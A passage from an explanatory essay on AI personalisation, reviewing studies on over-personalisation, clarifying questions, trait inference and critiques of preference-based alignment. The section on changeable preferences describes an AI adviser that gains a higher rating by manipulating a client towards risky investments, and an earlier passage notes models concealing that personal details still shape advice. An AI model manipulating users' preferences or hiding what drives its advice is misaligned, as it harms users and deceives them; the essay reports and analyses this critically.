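The check removed most of the irrelevant details but recovered few of the missing options. A model can evidently stop mentioning a user's age or job while still letting it influence the advice. This may be worse for the user, who no longer sees any sign of that influence.

Hu and colleagues found a trade-off with similar checks. The checks that reduced over-personalisation most (by up to 20%) often made the assistant worse at recalling facts about the user (by up to 8.5%). Gentler checks preserved recall but reduced over-personalisation by at most 6.7%.

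Relevance is also the wrong test for cases like the market coffee, because a coffee preference is relevant to a question about coffee. When Lu and colleagues had a model check only whether the preference was relevant to the request, it approved the preference in both situations in about 99% of pairs. A stricter prompt, which explained that a preference can be true and still not apply, worked somewhat better. With it, GPT-6 Astra followed the preference in both situations in 54% of pairs instead of 71%, and the share of pairs with two suitable answers rose from 18% to 27%.

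Okite and colleagues avoid the decision with Pref-Aligner, a system that answers the question without seeing any preferences, then edits the answer to suit the user. With Llama 3 70B, this cut the share of correct answers lost from 5.6% to about 1%. The method suits explanations, where the preference concerns only the presentation. It wouldn't work for recommending a restaurant to a vegetarian, because the first draft might suggest a steakhouse, and editing the tone wouldn't fix that.

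Users can also do some of the checking. According to Woodward, Gemini tries to show which personal information it used, and users can regenerate an answer without personalisation. This helps more with obvious errors, such as a coffee-themed tour of Australia, than with omitted options, which users are less likely to notice.

### Asking the user

An assistant that doesn't know whether a preference applies could ask the user. *PREFDISCO* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 21 models do this when they start with no information about the user. The researchers invented 100 people, each with preferences that depended on the problem, such as plain language for a medical question. A model could ask up to five questions before answering, and a simulated user replied truthfully but volunteered no information.

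Language models graded each answer from 1 to 5 on every relevant preference, with more weight on the ones that mattered most to the person. Li and colleagues compared the result with a generic answer and with an answer from the same model when it had the full list of preferences:

score = 100 × (grade after asking − generic grade) / (grade with full list − generic grade)

Suppose the generic answer gets 3.0 and the answer with the full list gets 4.0. If the answer after asking gets 3.4, the score is 40. If it gets 2.8, the score is −20, and the generic answer would have served the user better.

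The paper's headline result is that 29.0% of attempts to personalise matched people's preferences worse than a generic answer did. Each "attempt" is one model's average score on one type of task, and 61 of the 210 averages were negative. Two of the ten tasks, competition-style maths and logic puzzles, accounted for a third of those 61. Only four of the 21 models scored below zero on questions about social situations, the task closest to personal advice, and five did on medical questions. But no model closed more than about 40% of the gap between a generic answer and one written with full knowledge of the user on any task.

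Models asked fewer than 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to do better. But when the researchers forced models to ask a fixed number, more questions helped with social problems but made answers to maths and science problems match preferences less well. Personalisation also lowered accuracy, from 65.2% of problems solved without it to 61.8% with the full list of preferences and 60.1% after asking questions.

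All the users were simulated, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and Li and colleagues say they didn't study over-personalisation. Their study tests whether a model can find out what a stranger wants, which is harder than checking one doubtful preference with an easy question such as "Do you want coffee now, or would you rather wait for a better one?" The clarifying question about investment risk had that narrower purpose and was far more successful.

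### Traits behind the statements

Another proposal is to rely less on individual statements and more on the stable personality traits behind them. To test this, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discern the Traits Influencing Your Preferences?*, built PACIFIC, a dataset of 1,200 invented preferences labelled with the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Someone who likes well-organised tools, for example, counts as highly conscientious.

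The test asks a small model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, to predict which of four options a person would choose. None of the preferences in the prompt gives the answer away:

| Preferences in the prompt | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Five from a mixture of traits | 29% |
| Five that match the question's trait | 63% |
| The same five, with the trait named | 76% |
| Chosen by a standard search | 30% |
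| Chosen by a search trained on PACIFIC | 43% |

The paper emphasises the rise from 29% to 76%, but this requires someone to label each question and each preference with the correct trait. A real assistant would have to work out the traits itself. The trained search, which chooses preferences without these labels, reaches 43%.

Even the 76% isn't evidence that traits predict what people want, because Zhao and colleagues kept only questions whose correct answer expresses the same trait as the preference, so knowing the trait was bound to help. Real people are less consistent. A meticulous accountant, for example, may like unplanned holidays.

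The model was also poor at recognising half of the traits. It identified high openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness from people's preferences at least 95% of the time, but the low versions no more than 5% of the time. Zhao and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback has biased the model towards flattering judgements of people. As a result, someone who likes routine may keep getting suggestions for adventures.

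Inferring traits could also make over-personalisation worse. A liking for quiet dinners should affect restaurant recommendations and not much else. If the assistant infers from it that the user is introverted, that inference may start to influence advice about jobs, holidays and friends.

### Preferences as evidence

These remedies all try to serve the user's preferences more accurately. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target. It calls the usual view "preferentist". On this view, a person's values are their preferences, acting rationally means satisfying those preferences as far as possible, and a good AI system does this on the person's behalf.

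Their first objection is that people construct preferences from reasons and values, often on the spot, so the preference alone leaves out the information needed to apply it. Suppose a traveller tells an assistant "no hostels". A hostel with private rooms would be fine if they sleep badly in dormitories, but probably not if they were once robbed in a hostel. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes the same point about rankings, which record that someone prefers *a* to *b* but not why. This explains much of what goes wrong in *PairPref*, where the model has a rule about coffee but not the reason for it.

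Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object to how researchers infer preferences from choices. The Bradley-Terry formula treats people's mistakes as random, but many are systematic. People fear losses more than they value equal gains, and the wording of a question changes their answer. Collecting more choices averages out random mistakes but not systematic ones. They also cite a result that choices alone can't even rule out the absurd hypothesis that someone is trying to get what they least want. To learn what is good for a person, a system therefore needs some assumptions that don't come from the person's choices.

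A third objection is that preferences change and depend on context, so it is unclear which ones a general assistant should satisfy. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that even methods designed for diverse users treat preferences as static. Personalised tuning mostly does the same, because the personal score r(x, y, u) has no term for time.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. Preferences would still be important evidence, much as a doctor listens carefully to what a patient wants without treating it as a prescription. This account of good advice is persuasive but hard to train a model on. People may never agree on what a good assistant would say to someone who wants to leave their job, even though it is easy to collect a million choices between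 replies.

### When the adviser changes the preference

An assistant can also influence the preferences it is supposed to serve. A traveller who keeps getting coffee-themed itineraries will visit more coffee shops, and the record of those visits will seem to confirm the profile.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formally models decision-making in which the AI system's actions can change the user's preferences. It shows that training methods that assume fixed preferences can reward a system for changing those preferences in ways the user may not want.

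A hypothetical client rates a cautious portfolio 6 out of 10 and a risky one 3. After months of enthusiastic messages about risky shares, the client would rate the cautious one 4 and the risky one 8. An adviser that aims for the highest final rating would therefore send the messages and sell the risky portfolio, for a rating of 8 instead of 6. Judging the adviser by the client's original ratings removes this incentive. But if the client has since learned something about investing, it also ties the advice to opinions they no longer hold, as in the steakhouse example. An adviser that had to satisfy both the old and the new preferences might avoid saying anything that could change the client's mind, including useful facts.

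The paper compares eight definitions of serving someone whose preferences can change. Each one either permits unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be much use, so the paper concludes that there may be no straightforward solution.

### Who decides what is good for the user

The natural objection is that overriding what people say they want is paternalistic. Adults are entitled to make choices that others consider unwise, and they usually know more about their own lives than an assistant does. An assistant that claims to serve someone's "real" interests can also be wrong about them, or serve its developer's interests instead. For example, warning models that answers about risk are unreliable led them to override clients who wanted no risk.

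*Full-Stack Alignment* discusses proposals by economists and others to use "laundered" preferences, meaning what people would want without their errors. Correcting preferences for bias in this way doesn't avoid the problem, because someone has to choose a standard from outside the preferences to decide what counts as an error.

The reply is strongest when a preference clearly applies and the user understands the consequences, but it is much weaker against most of the faults in this section. The coffee lover never asked for a coffee-themed tour of Australia, so leaving out the coffee shops doesn't override anything. When it is unclear whether a preference applies, as at the market, the assistant can mention the conflict and let the user choose. It can also tell a client that a risky portfolio doesn't suit their circumstances without refusing to discuss it.

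*Personalisation within Bounds* (Kirk et al., 2023) offers a way to handle the remaining conflicts. It proposes that individuals should be free to personalise a model within limits set by society. Governments would set limits that nobody can switch off, companies could add their own, and users would decide everything else. Financial advice already works roughly like this. A client can choose a blunt or chatty adviser and ask for green investments, but regulators require the advice to be suitable regardless of what the client likes to hear.

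Such limits need a legitimate process to set them, and they may differ between countries. They work best against serious, recognisable harms. A tour with too many coffee shops breaks no law or company policy, so an assistant that stays within the limits still has to judge when a preference applies.
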